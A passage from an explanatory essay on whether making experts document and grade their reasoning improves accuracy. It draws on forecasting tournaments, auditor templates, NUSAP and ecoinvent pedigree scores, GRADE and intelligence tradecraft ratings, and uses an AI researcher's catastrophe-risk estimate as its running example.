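For the other half, forecasters from a separate part of the tournament rated how useful each of her explanations was for their own forecasts and how well it applied the course. Each explanation received about 11 ratings on average. Participants knew roughly how the grading worked but not which habits counted, so they couldn't raise their grades just by adding links.

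When the team averaged the forecasts within each group, the people graded on process did worst. Their average forecasts scored .33, compared with .28 for the people graded on accuracy and .30 for those graded on both. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave about 59% to the eventual outcome would score .33, and someone who always gave about 63% would score .28. The gap was even smaller for individual forecasters, and on another measure of error it wasn't statistically significant.

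The gap grew over time, as the team had predicted. They had reasoned that standard practices protect people from common mistakes but can also stop them from trying something new when circumstances change. They had also expected the process group to be more accurate at the start, but individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions.

The course's advice may not have been to blame. In all three groups, forecasters who reported applying more of it were more accurate, and the relationship was about equally strong in each. The people graded on process followed the advice more diligently but were less accurate overall. Perhaps good forecasters tend to have these habits, but rewarding people for the habits doesn't make them forecast well.

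Differences in feedback could also explain part of the gap. People graded on accuracy received new scores about three times a month. People graded on process could see how the questions turned out, but they got a detailed breakdown of their own accuracy only after the season ended. They may have done worse because they learned less about their mistakes rather than because they were graded on process.

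The experiment also can't show whether writing explanations makes people less accurate, because people in all three groups wrote them. It compared different ways of grading people who were already keeping records.

The process group made worse forecasts, but its explanations were slightly more useful to other people. Raters saw the explanations without the writer's name or probability, and changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of readings. The figure was 8.2% for explanations by people graded on accuracy and 9.9% for people graded on both. About 85% of these changes made the rater more accurate. The average improvement per change was about the same for all three groups, so the process group's explanations helped more because they led to more changes.

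Raters judged the process group's explanations more useful, perhaps partly because the group wrote more. The advantage disappeared once the team controlled for the explanations' length and the number of course concepts the writers said they had used. The inquiry should be a little wary of this, since a long record that cites all the approved concepts might impress its readers for the same reason.

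Still, more accurate forecasters tended to write explanations that the raters found more useful, with a correlation of 0.27. That accounts for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy, so a reader who tried to pick out the best forecasters from their explanations would do better than chance but make many mistakes.

The team also had a group of forecasters who weren't accountable for anything, and their average forecasts scored .41, much worse than any other group's. This gap may not be due to the lack of accountability, because the team didn't assign people to this group at random from the same pool. Its members joined after seeing media coverage of the tournament, faced fewer entry requirements, used a separate platform, and received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably didn't cause the gap, since trained and untrained forecasters did about equally well in another comparison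 (.28 and .27), but the other differences could explain some or all of it.

### Putting reasons into words

Polanyi warned that paying attention to the parts of a skill can interfere with using it. The best-known experimental support comes from research on eyewitness memory. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. The others did an unrelated task, such as listing US states and their capitals. Those who described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

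In 2014, a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment using methods they had registered in advance. When people described the robber immediately after the video and saw the lineup later, they were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who hadn't described him. When they waited 20 minutes before describing him and then went straight to the lineup, the difference was 16 points. The effect seems to be real, but its size depends heavily on when people describe the robber.

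Giving reasons can also change what people like. In a study published in 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for *Consumer Reports*. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters' rankings (an average correlation of .55). The ratings of students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less (.11). Wilson and Schooler thought these students had come up with reasons that were easy to put into words, and had then adjusted their preferences to fit.

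Neither result applies much to the researcher's first two steps. People remember faces without words, but her 25% came from a survey and a report, which were already in words. A student who changes her mind about jam hasn't made a factual mistake unless we assume that the expert tasters are right about what she should enjoy. The results are more relevant to the researcher's 50%, which comes from years of watching safety fixes fail. If she has to explain it, she may think of the failures that are easiest to describe and change her number to match them.

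Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen tested something closer to this in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. People can judge a new case by remembering similar ones or by applying a rule that adds up the evidence. The researchers suspected that having to justify a judgment would push people from memories to rules, which would make them less accurate on some tasks and more accurate on others. They ran an experiment on each kind of task and asked for justifications on randomly chosen trials. The justifications made no difference to accuracy or to how people reached their judgments. That is mildly reassuring for the researcher, but she has much more experience that justification could disrupt than someone who learns a task in a laboratory.

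An earlier paper, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), did find a difference. In three studies, people who had to answer for their reasoning did better than people who had to answer for their results on additive tasks, in which each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the answer. Estimating a house's price from its floor area and garden size is roughly this kind of task. The advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks, in which the importance of each piece of evidence depends on the others, such as judging whether two medicines are dangerous together.

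The researcher's estimate seems more like judging the medicines than judging the house. She multiplies her three steps instead of adding them because unintended goals matter a great deal in a system that can cause a catastrophe but hardly at all in a weak one. If the results apply to her estimate, asking her to account for her reasoning would help least with combining the steps.

When Sluga repeated the additive task, the people accountable for their reasoning again did better, but the effect was much weaker. In another experiment in the dissertation, participants had to combine past information with feedback in a changing environment, and those accountable for results did slightly better. Sluga concludes that the dissertation's experiments don't justify a general preference for grading people on process.

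Sluga also failed to replicate an older result that matters more here because it concerned probabilities. In that study, people who had to explain their reasoning gave more accurate probabilities than people who had to answer for their results. But the experimenters had promised a prize to the five most accurate people in the results group, which may have encouraged extreme forecasts. Someone who believes 75% has reason to say 95%, because a cautious forecast is unlikely to win. Sluga's experiment also wasn't an exact copy, since participants answered for their predictions and not for the probabilities they attached to them.

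Patil and colleagues point out another problem with these comparisons. In most of the experiments, people who had to answer for their reasoning expected an interview about how they made their decisions, and may have taken this as a sign that the experimenter valued their views. Many of those who had to answer for their results met nobody and simply received a bonus if they did well. Some of the apparent benefit of explaining one's reasoning could therefore come from being treated with respect. If so, the inquiry might get more from an hour's conversation with the researcher than from a form that asks for the same information.

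### What detailed templates did to auditors

Auditors have to document how they assess the risk of fraud, and their supervisors review what they write. *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses* (Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis) tested whether the layout of the record affects the assessment. The participants were 108 practicing auditors from large international firms. Half, with an average of four years' experience, prepared the records, and the rest, with an average of almost nine years, reviewed them.

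The auditors read a case based on a real company in which someone had misappropriated assets. The file contained 126 pieces of evidence about the company's control environment, meaning things like management's integrity, the work of the board, and how the company divided up responsibilities. Each preparer had to document how well this environment could prevent fraud, using one of three templates:

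- The supporting template asked for evidence that backed up the auditor's conclusion.
- The balanced template asked for important positive and negative evidence.
- The component template asked for important positive and negative evidence about each component of the control environment.

Preparers then rated ten risk factors on a scale from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). Two people who had worked on the real audit had identified four of the ten as serious weaknesses, and three audit partners who hadn't worked on it confirmed this. The weaknesses included management's attitude toward overriding the company's controls and a failure to divide important duties between people.

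The component template produced the longest records but the worst ratings of the four weaknesses.

| | Supporting | Balanced | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence recorded | 21.0 | 27.9 | 51.9 |
| Of these, positive | 7.9 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
| Preparers' rating of the four weaknesses | 3.89 | 3.94 | 5.61 |
| Average distance from the partners' ratings | 1.69 | 1.64 | 2.89 |
| Reviewers' rating of the four weaknesses | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.60 |

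All three groups gave similar ratings to the six factors that were actual strengths, so the auditors with the component template weren't more optimistic about everything.

Agoglia and colleagues think that reassuring evidence diluted the warning signs. Even a troubled company does most things properly, so an auditor who has to write something about every component will record many positive items. The more she writes, the less weight each item gets. Assuming that every item that wasn't positive was negative, the component records contained about 18 warning signs each, compared with 13 in the balanced records, but warning signs made up only about 36% of the component records and 48% of the balanced ones. An auditor who went by the general impression of her own record would therefore have found a component record more reassuring, even though it listed more warning signs.

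This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiment didn't measure how much weight auditors gave each item. Other research makes it more plausible. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that accountability can make people more easily distracted by barely relevant information, perhaps because they don't want anyone to accuse them of ignoring it.

The same thing could happen to the AI researcher. If she had to fill in the inquiry's template with the strengths and weaknesses of 15 safeguards that AI companies use, she might write something encouraging about 12 of them and then lower her estimate from 50% to 35%. That would be right if the safeguards were independent and any one of them could stop a dangerous system. But if all 15 depend on people noticing the problem in time, and she doubts that they will, the 12 encouraging entries should hardly affect her estimate.

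The reviewers corrected much of the error. They saw their preparer's record and ratings before giving their own, and their ratings no longer differed to a statistically significant degree between the three templates. The correction came mainly from reviewers who said they had a lot of experience reviewing this kind of assessment. Among those who reviewed component records, the more experienced half rated the weaknesses 3.79 on average, close to the ratings in the other groups. The less experienced half rated them 5.03, which suggests that they stayed closer to the preparer's ratings. These groups are small, and the auditors rated their own experience, so the more experienced reviewers might also have differed in other ways.

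The inquiry may not be able to copy this safeguard. The reviewers had the whole case file, so they could notice what a preparer had missed or played down, which a reader with only the record can't do. It is also less clear who would count as an experienced reviewer. An audit manager may have seen weak controls at companies where fraud was later uncovered, but nobody has reviewed estimates of AI catastrophe and then found out which were right.

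The experiment shows that one template can do worse than another. It can't show whether documentation does more harm than good, because all of the preparers had to document their assessments. Earlier experiments compared auditors who had to justify their decisions with auditors who didn't, and Agoglia and colleagues say these found that the requirement can affect judgments. An earlier experiment by Agoglia and other colleagues also found that component records were associated with the lowest assessments of overall fraud risk.

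If the inquiry wants a template, the results favor a short one. It could ask the researcher for the few pieces of evidence, on both sides, that most affected her estimate, and leave out headings under which she has nothing important to say. The inquiry probably shouldn't rely on a supporting template, even though it did about as well as the balanced one here. That result is surprising, since a supporting template encourages people to collect only evidence that agrees with them. But the auditors were assessing a company with real weaknesses, so those who looked for evidence to support their suspicions found it. In a company with good controls, the same template might have made unfounded suspicions look well supported.

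### Questions that never resolve

All these experimenters had something to check people's answers against. The forecasters' questions closed within months, the robber was in the video, and the auditors' case came from a company where someone had committed fraud. An inquiry into AI catastrophe has no such standard. It could ask senior researchers to supply one, as the audit partners did, but the inquiry is trying to assess the judgment of people like them.

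Waiting until 2050 wouldn't help much either. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the researcher's 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.02 and a colleague's 2% forecast will have a score of 0.0008. The colleague will look better even if 10% was the more reasonable estimate. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

We would need many similar questions to tell the two forecasters apart by their scores. Suppose each event has a 10% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 10% while the other always says 2%. The first will do better by about 0.013 per question on average, but the difference will vary by chance far more than that from question to question (the standard deviation is about 0.096). We would need around 225 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference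 seriously, but the tournament had 137 questions and the inquiry has one.

Tetlock and Mellers list further objections to scoring analysts on accuracy, several of which apply here. A warning can prevent the event it predicts, so a good forecast can look like a false alarm. They cite the Y2K bug as a case that people still argue about. Deadlines are also arbitrary. An expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the five years but closer to the truth than most of her colleagues. Some forecasts depend on a policy that nobody adopts. An analyst may also overstate a danger on purpose because underestimating it would be much worse.

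Supporters of scoring reply that a rough measure is better than none. That is reasonable for the researcher's 80% estimate, which people may be able to check by 2035. But the Good Judgment Project's team thought its results were most relevant to forecasts one or two years ahead, and left open whether they would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback.

For the main question, the inquiry can't use the approach that worked best in the tournament, because it can't grade the researcher on accuracy or tell her how she is doing. It can only grade her record or leave her alone, and the tournament had no properly randomized group for comparing those two options. The evidence that accountability works better than no accountability comes mostly from short laboratory studies in which people answered to an audience whose views they didn't know.

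The inquiry could run its own experiment by asking half of its experts for a number alone and the other half for a number with a record, then comparing the estimates. This would show how much the requirement changes the estimates, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

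## Whether evidence ratings and tradecraft scores can be trusted

An inquiry that collects evidence records still has to decide how much weight to give each one. One shortcut is to have someone grade them, since a minister can read a grade quickly and will probably never read forty pages of reasoning. Climate scientists, doctors, environmental analysts and intelligence agencies all grade evidence in some way.

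A grade can mislead even when the grader is competent and honest. Two graders may grade the same record differently, or agree only because both reward tidy headings. They may also correctly recognize good reasoning behind an estimate that turns out to be badly wrong. Researchers have often checked whether graders agree, less often whether grades reflect good reasoning, and very rarely whether well-graded estimates are more accurate.

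### Giving a number a pedigree

Scientists usually have a good idea of how reliable their own figures are, but other people tend to presume that the figures are sound. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, present NUSAP, a notation designed by Funtowicz and Ravetz for recording a number's reliability alongside the number itself. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the plus or minus. The assessment is a grade from 0 to 1 for how far to trust the figure, and the pedigree is the set of scores behind that grade. Spread and assessment are separate because a number can be precise but wrong, just as a marksman with a faulty sight can put every shot in a tight cluster well away from the bullseye.

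To work out the grade, an assessor gives the number three pedigree scores, each from 0 to 4, for the model behind it, the data, and how widely other specialists accept it. Data from controlled experiments score 4, field data 3, calculated data 2, educated guesses 1 and pure guesses 0. For acceptance, 4 means everyone except cranks agrees, and 2 means there are competing schools. The grade is the sum of the three scores divided by 12.

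Costanza and colleagues try this on a forecast that the Earth would warm by 1.6°C to 4.5°C over the following 40 years. They score it 2 on every criterion, for a grade of 6/12, and write the forecast as 3°C ± 50% [0.5].

An assessor might score the AI researcher's three estimates like this:

| Estimate | Model | Data | Acceptance | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% that someone builds systems capable of catastrophe | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
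| 25% that some pursue dangerous unintended goals | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 50% that no one stops them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Under NUSAP, the product of several numbers takes the lowest grade among them, so the researcher would have to write her estimate as 10% [0.2]. A better survey might raise the second grade, but it wouldn't raise the overall grade, because the third estimate would still be the weakest.

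Another NUSAP rule increases the grade by up to half when two independent methods give nearly the same figure. This is sensible if the methods are in fact independent, but an assessor who didn't notice that the researcher had double-counted the survey would wrongly raise her grade.

Averaging the scores also loses information. A number with excellent data and no theory (scores of 4, 0 and 2) gets the same 0.5 as one that is mediocre throughout. Costanza and colleagues call the grade "a simple and suggestive index, and not a measured quantity", and warn against using it in elaborate mathematics.

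Guidance on NUSAP from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, avoids some of the averaging. Several experts score the same number, and a diagram shows the lowest and highest score on each criterion, so readers can see where the experts disagree. PBL also recommends comparing each number's pedigree with its influence on the final result, since a poorly supported number matters little if the result hardly depends on it. The researcher's third estimate has the weakest support, and moving it across the range she would accept, from 20% to 80%, quadruples her total.

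### Turning scores into a range

Environmental analysts use a scheme derived from this one on a much larger scale. A life-cycle assessment adds up the resources and pollution involved in a product, from raw materials to disposal, and can draw on many figures of uneven quality. Weidema and Wesnæs (1996), in *Data quality management for life cycle inventories*, proposed scoring each figure on five indicators and demonstrated the method on the energy needed to produce a kilogram of rye bread. They argued that listing the scores would show analysts where a study's data were weak and help them collect better data.

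ecoinvent, a widely used database for such assessments, goes further and converts the scores into an uncertainty range. Data providers score each figure from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how reliable the source is, how complete the sample is, and how closely the data match the time, place and technology under study. Each score adds to the variance, a measure of spread, of the figure's logarithm. Working with logarithms makes the errors proportional, so that a true value of twice the estimate is as likely as a true value of half of it.

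| Amount added by a score of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Completeness | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Time | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Place | 0 | 0.000025 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.002 |
| Technology | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Suppose an analyst estimates that a factory uses 100 units of electricity per batch. Even perfect data on electricity use start with a variance of 0.0006, because consumption fluctuates and measurements contain errors. The analyst took the figure from a plant that makes the same product with different technology, so she scores it 3 for technology and 2 for everything else. The total variance is

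0.0006 + 0.0006 + 0.0001 + 0.0002 + 0.000025 + 0.008 = 0.009525

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.098. According to ecoinvent, the 95% range extends two standard deviations in each direction on the logarithmic scale. Dividing and multiplying the estimate by e^(2 × 0.098), or about 1.22, gives a range of 82 to 122.

A second analyst looks at the same plant, decides that its product is only related to the factory's, and scores technology 4 instead of 3. The variance rises to 0.041525, the multiplier rises to 1.50, and the range becomes 67 to 150, more than twice as wide as before. A one-step change in another score might have little effect. Changing reliability from 2 to 3 instead would have made the range 81 to 123, and changing place from 2 to 3 would have left it at 82 to 122.

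Analysts seem to agree fairly well on pedigree scores. Ciroth (2012), in *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*, notes that Weidema revised the original scheme in 1998 after testing it on several users. Seven people scored the same ten datasets, taking less than ten minutes on average for each. They gave the same score most of the time and usually differed by only one step when they disagreed. Fewer than 10% of all the scores differed in a way that affected the overall assessment. These results are encouraging for a small test, but some categories remain hard to apply. Ciroth asks, for example, whether a bus counts as a "related" process when the analyst is studying a car.

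But the range also depends on the numbers in the table, which could be wrong even if analysts agreed on every score. The scheme is meant to show how well supported other people's numbers are, yet Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*, say that the database's earlier factors came from expert judgment "without (documented) empirical foundation".

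Ciroth tried to derive better factors from data. For technology, Ciroth started with mid-sized diesel cars that met one European emission standard and drove in cities. Ciroth then added cars of other sizes and standards, which corresponds to a score of 3, and measured how much the proportional spread of emissions grew. It grew by a factor of 1.65 in a German database, while a similar exercise with light trucks in an American database gave 1.07. If we treat these factors as geometric standard deviations, as Ciroth labels them, and keep the factory's other scores the same, the range would be about 37 to 273 with the German data and 86 to 117 with the American data. Ciroth preferred the German figure, partly because the American database gave many vehicles identical emissions, which seemed unrealistic.

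A single factor can also cover quantities that behave very differently. For transport data going back 20 years, the German database gave an overall factor of 1.29. The factor for carbon dioxide was only 1.01, because emissions had barely changed. For sulfur dioxide, which governments had since regulated, it was 3.86. An analyst who used 1.29 for both would overstate the uncertainty for carbon dioxide and greatly understate it for sulfur dioxide.

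In a talk about the project, Ciroth (2013) called the new factors "different, but not very different" from the old ones overall. However, ecoinvent acknowledges in its guidelines that its factors for reliability and technology may be too low. According to *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (2026), ecoinvent still accepts that the method needs validation, including comparisons with uncertainty estimated from data.

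### Precise answers from rough scores

The factory's range of 82 to 122 shows why critics complain of false precision. One person picked the scores from short verbal descriptions and other people picked the variances, yet the range looks as if it were calculated from a sample. The ecoinvent guidelines also note that the range leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong or that someone made a mistake.

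The range also can't get very wide. If the analyst gives her electricity figure the worst possible score on all five indicators, she gets 40 to 250, so she has no way to say that she doesn't know the answer to within a factor of ten. If the figure is an industry expert's estimate, which scores 4 for reliability, and it gets the best score on the other four indicators, the range is 83 to 120, and only a good expert would be that accurate that often.

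Defenders can reply that the alternative is usually no range at all. ecoinvent uses its formula where a figure comes from a single source with no stated uncertainty. Someone who finds a bare "100" in a database will probably treat it as exact, which is worse than treating it as somewhere between 82 and 122. Costanza and colleagues similarly argue that without grades, policymakers must either learn the details of the research or accept its results without knowing their quality. Publishing a rough score also lets other people find out if it's wrong, which they can't do with a judgment that an analyst keeps to herself. Ciroth could check ecoinvent's factors because ecoinvent had printed them in a table.

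This is a good argument for publishing scores, but a weaker one for converting them into ranges. In *The Many Dimensions of Uncertainty Analysis in LCA*, Norris argues that analysts shouldn't turn qualitative ratings into probability distributions unless someone has carefully tested the conversion, and that it would be much better to ask the experts how uncertain they are in the first place.

Norris also points out that a grade for each number doesn't show how the numbers are related. Suppose one product's emissions are between 10 and 100 units and another's are between 20 and 130. These ranges overlap a lot, but if most of the uncertainty comes from a power plant that supplies both factories, we might still be almost certain that the first product is cleaner. Similarly, the researcher might have no idea whether the risk from AI is 2% or 20% but be fairly sure that a particular safety rule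 would reduce it. If the inquiry labeled her estimates of the risk with and without the rule "low quality", a reader might wrongly conclude that she had nothing useful to say about the rule.

A crude formula may be the best option for a database with many thousands of figures, because asking an expert about each one is impractical. The inquiry has perhaps ten experts and can ask them for their ranges. It also has no data comparable to Ciroth's emissions data to show how much wider the range should be for a source that scores 3 instead of 2. It would do better to use pedigree scores only to show which parts of an estimate are weakest.

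### Confidence ratings in climate science and medicine

The IPCC's climate scientists grade both the evidence for a finding and the level of agreement about it, with nine possible combinations of grades. Under the panel's guidance, their confidence in the finding should generally increase with more robust evidence and higher agreement.

Confidence in this sense is how well supported a probability is, not the probability itself. An author could have very high confidence that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six, and very low confidence in the AI researcher's 50%. Reporting both avoids one kind of false precision, because an author can state a probability while admitting that it has little support.

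The guidance doesn't give a formula for turning a position on the grid into a confidence level, so two teams could both find medium evidence and high agreement, then choose different levels without breaking any rule. There doesn't seem to be a published test in which separate teams graded the same findings, so it's hard to say how often this happens. Usage does vary between disciplines. In the panel's fifth assessment, authors covering the physical climate often stated probabilities, while those covering its effects on people and ecosystems mostly stated only confidence.

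"High agreement" can also mean different things. Ten experts who reached the same conclusion from separate evidence give it stronger support than ten who all read the same survey, but an assessor who only counts opinions would give both groups the same grade. This would be a problem in the study of AI catastrophe, a small field in which many people know each other and read the same reports.

Medical researchers have tested their main rating scheme, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), more thoroughly. Panels that write treatment guidelines use it to rate the evidence for a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Graders then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, inconsistent results or too few patients, and they can raise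 it for reasons such as a very large effect.

In 2013, Reem Mustafa and colleagues tested whether GRADE helps raters agree. Ten graduate students and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE rated the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by general impression and then using GRADE. On a measure of inter-rater reliability where 1 is perfect agreement, a pair of students scored 0.31 by impression and 0.66 with GRADE, while a pair of developers scored 0.27 and 0.72. Even GRADE's developers agreed no better than students when rating by impression, but both groups agreed fairly well when they used the scheme.

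Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues then tested whether the grades predict which estimates hold up. They prepared 160 summaries of evidence on questions that already had high-quality answers, and professional reviewers graded the summaries using an American version of GRADE. The researchers then checked which estimates matched the high-quality answers. The grades were only slightly better than chance at predicting which estimates would hold up (0.56 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Estimates with high grades held up less often than people expected, and those with low grades held up more often.

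GRADE can still be useful, since a doctor may reasonably want to know that a recommendation depends on three small studies, even if the studies turn out to be right. But graders can agree closely with each other while their grades remain a poor guide to which estimates will last. People using GRADE also had far better evidence to work with than anyone grading estimates of AI catastrophe will have.

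The schemes differ most in how they treat an expert's opinion that has no studies behind it.

| Scheme | What happens to the opinion |
|---|---|
| NUSAP | The number stays, with a data score of 1 for an educated guess or 0 for a pure guess |
| ecoinvent | The number stays, with a reliability score of 4 if the person is qualified and 5 if not |
| IPCC | Authors can describe the evidence and agreement, but shouldn't state a confidence level if both are poor |
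| GRADE | The opinion doesn't count as evidence, though what the expert has observed may count |

GRADE's distinction seems useful for the AI researcher. The 40 or so safety fixes that she followed over six years are observations. A panel could ask how she chose them, how many failed and whether the systems involved resemble the ones she is worried about. It would probably rate them as low or very low quality evidence. Her 50% is her interpretation of them, and another expert could look at the same fixes and say 20%.

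### Scoring intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies grade the whole written argument. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, Congress told the agencies to adopt standards for analysis. The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose nine tradecraft standards tell analysts to:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
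- express and explain uncertainty
- distinguish information from assumptions and judgments
- analyze alternatives
- show why the report matters to its readers and what follows from it
- argue clearly and logically
- explain how their judgments have changed or stayed the same
- make accurate judgments
- use charts and other visual material where appropriate

ODNI's evaluators score reports against these standards with a 26-page guide called the Rating Scale. For most standards, they choose poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3). For accuracy, they usually can't know yet whether a judgment is right, so they mark it as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned. These labels show how definite the judgment is, but not whether it's true.

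The SWARM Project, a research group, ran what seems to be the first published test of whether people can apply the scale consistently. It recruited 15 raters at the University of Melbourne, all current or former graduate students who had experience marking essays. The raters trained for two hours, discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to interpret the standards, and spent four days scoring 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. The researchers left out the standard on changes in judgment because there were no earlier reports to compare these with.

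| Raters whose scores were averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

The group used a convention that rates reliability below 0.40 as poor and from 0.60 to 0.74 as good. A reliability of 0.37 means little more than a third of the variation in individual scores came from differences between the reports. The rest came from the raters, some of whom were stricter than others or cared about different things. If the inquiry hired one person to score its experts' records, an expert's score could depend more on who read her record than on what she wrote.

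Three raters did much better. Dropping the standard on visual material raised their reliability from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling their number. ODNI's procedure also uses three people, but two of them agree on a score and the third checks it, an arrangement the study didn't test. The study's raters were also new to the scale, and its problems were simpler than real ones. Experienced evaluators might agree more, but real reports might be harder to agree on.

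Averaging removes the quirks that differ from one rater to another, but not those they share. If all 15 raters gave extra marks for neat formatting, their average score could be very reliable and still reward formatting.

The raters suspected something like this. In a discussion afterward, several said the scale encouraged box-ticking. One said that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when a report did this badly. Another had seen a report score very well without addressing the question. A third complained that an analyst who stated a probability without explaining it would get "fair", while one who tried to explain it and got it wrong would lose marks. If the inquiry used the same scale, the researcher might score higher by leaving her 50% unexplained.

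Tim van Gelder, a member of the SWARM group, thinks tired or bored raters are especially likely to judge by appearances. To judge whether an analyst has properly separated her assumptions from her information, a rater must work out what she is assuming, including anything she hasn't noticed herself. It is much easier to look for a heading that says "Assumptions". Van Gelder also finds that some standards combine different things, such as describing sources and describing methods, while others overlap. For example, an analyst can hardly argue well for one explanation without considering the alternatives.

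Adding up the scores can also rank an illogical report above a good one. Eight of the standards have scores from 0 to 3, so the maximum is 24. A report with hopeless logic that is excellent in every other way gets 21, while a report that is good at everything gets 16. Multiplying the scores would reduce the illogical report to 0, but it would do the same to a brilliant report with no charts. Van Gelder prefers a rule proposed by Mark Burgman, another member of the group, under which a report can't be excellent overall unless its reasoning is excellent and everything else is at least good. The Rating Scale has no instruction to calculate a total, but van Gelder suspects managers will want one.

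The scale's twenty-six pages may also be too little guidance for a beginner and a nuisance for an expert. Van Gelder compares an experienced fire captain, who can judge a building safe because nothing looks wrong, with a new recruit who has to go through a checklist. An expert reviewer could often save time by looking for serious faults instead of checking for every virtue.

Still, van Gelder credits the standards with "a great deal of wisdom accumulated over many decades". In another SWARM study, the scores broadly matched the judgments of the group's own experts, who had assessed the same reports in a different way. This suggests that the scores reflect more than headings, but the support is modest because nobody knows how good the experts' judgments were. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapts the nine standards and the 0-to-3 scale to rate how well an AI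 system explains its results to an intelligence analyst.

### Good reasoning on paper and accurate forecasts

None of this shows whether reports with high scores contain better predictions. Tetlock and Mellers have questioned the assumption that they do, and no published study seems to compare Rating Scale scores with what later happened. The closest evidence comes from the forecasting tournament, where people who wrote more useful explanations tended to be somewhat more accurate.

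Researchers have done more work on structured analytic techniques, which agencies teach partly to help analysts meet the standards. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks where they conflict, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The completed table is the kind of record a reviewer would like to see.

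RAND, an American research organization, reviewed these techniques in 2016 and found that the intelligence agencies had no systematic way of evaluating whether they worked. In a small sample of intelligence reports, it found that those using the techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications. The wider range may well be valuable to a policymaker, but the comparison didn't establish that the reports were more accurate, and analysts may have used the techniques on questions that already had many possible answers.

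David Mandel, a Canadian defense scientist, and two colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses by asking 50 intelligence analysts to estimate probabilities from evidence. Some of the analysts had just learned the technique and had to use it, while the others could work however they liked. Those who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Making each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts reduced the error by 61%, without requiring any record of their reasoning.

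Mandel, Tetlock and other colleagues have suggested two reasons why structured techniques might not improve analysts' judgments. Splitting a judgment into many small steps gives analysts more opportunities to be inconsistent, so it can add random error while making the work look more rigorous. The techniques also tend to correct for only one bias, usually overconfidence, when an analyst may be underconfident. Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very good on the whole, with most of the remaining error due to underconfidence. A procedure that made those analysts list more doubts would probably have made their forecasts worse.

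Defenders can support the standards without claiming that they improve every forecast. The 2002 estimate on Iraq relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, for its claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. If analysts had been required to describe the credibility of their sources, they might still have believed him, but a careful reader could have objected. Robert Cardillo, a former senior official at ODNI, said in 2010 that the directive "injects rigor into our processes and products". His critics could accept that and still ask for evidence that the rigor improves predictions.

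The agencies could probably check whether reports with better tradecraft scores were right more often. ODNI's guide tells evaluators to enter their scores in a database, and many of the reports they score contain predictions that have since come true or failed. The inquiry could do something similar for claims that resolve within a few years, such as whether AI systems will reach a particular capability by 2030. Three people would score each record in advance, and the inquiry would keep the scores until the answers are known.

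## Case reports from medicine, child protection and safety engineering

Doctors, social workers and aircraft engineers have had to document their judgments for decades, long enough to learn what their reviewers check and to find shortcuts. Experiments and rating tests last only days or months. Researchers have timed how long doctors spend keeping records and searched millions of their notes, and official reviews have examined the paperwork in English child protection and British military aviation.

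### Clinical notes

*Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* (2025) timed 23 clinicians at the US Veterans Health Administration during 211 appointments. On average, they spent 35% of an in-person visit on the patient's electronic record, or about 8 minutes out of 24. The share ranged from nearly 20% to over 50% across clinicians. Emergency physicians in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (2026) spent more than a third of their shifts at a computer and did another one to two hours of computer work afterwards.

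Verma, Ivanov and colleagues (2020), in *Analyses of electronic health records utilization in a large community hospital*, used software to monitor 248 doctors and found that they spent an average of 3.8 hours a day, or 37% of the working day, on electronic health records. Earlier surveys had suggested four to six hours. The surveyed doctors may have overestimated, but the software only counted time when a doctor was typing, clicking or moving the mouse enough, so it could have missed time spent sitting still and reading a long report.

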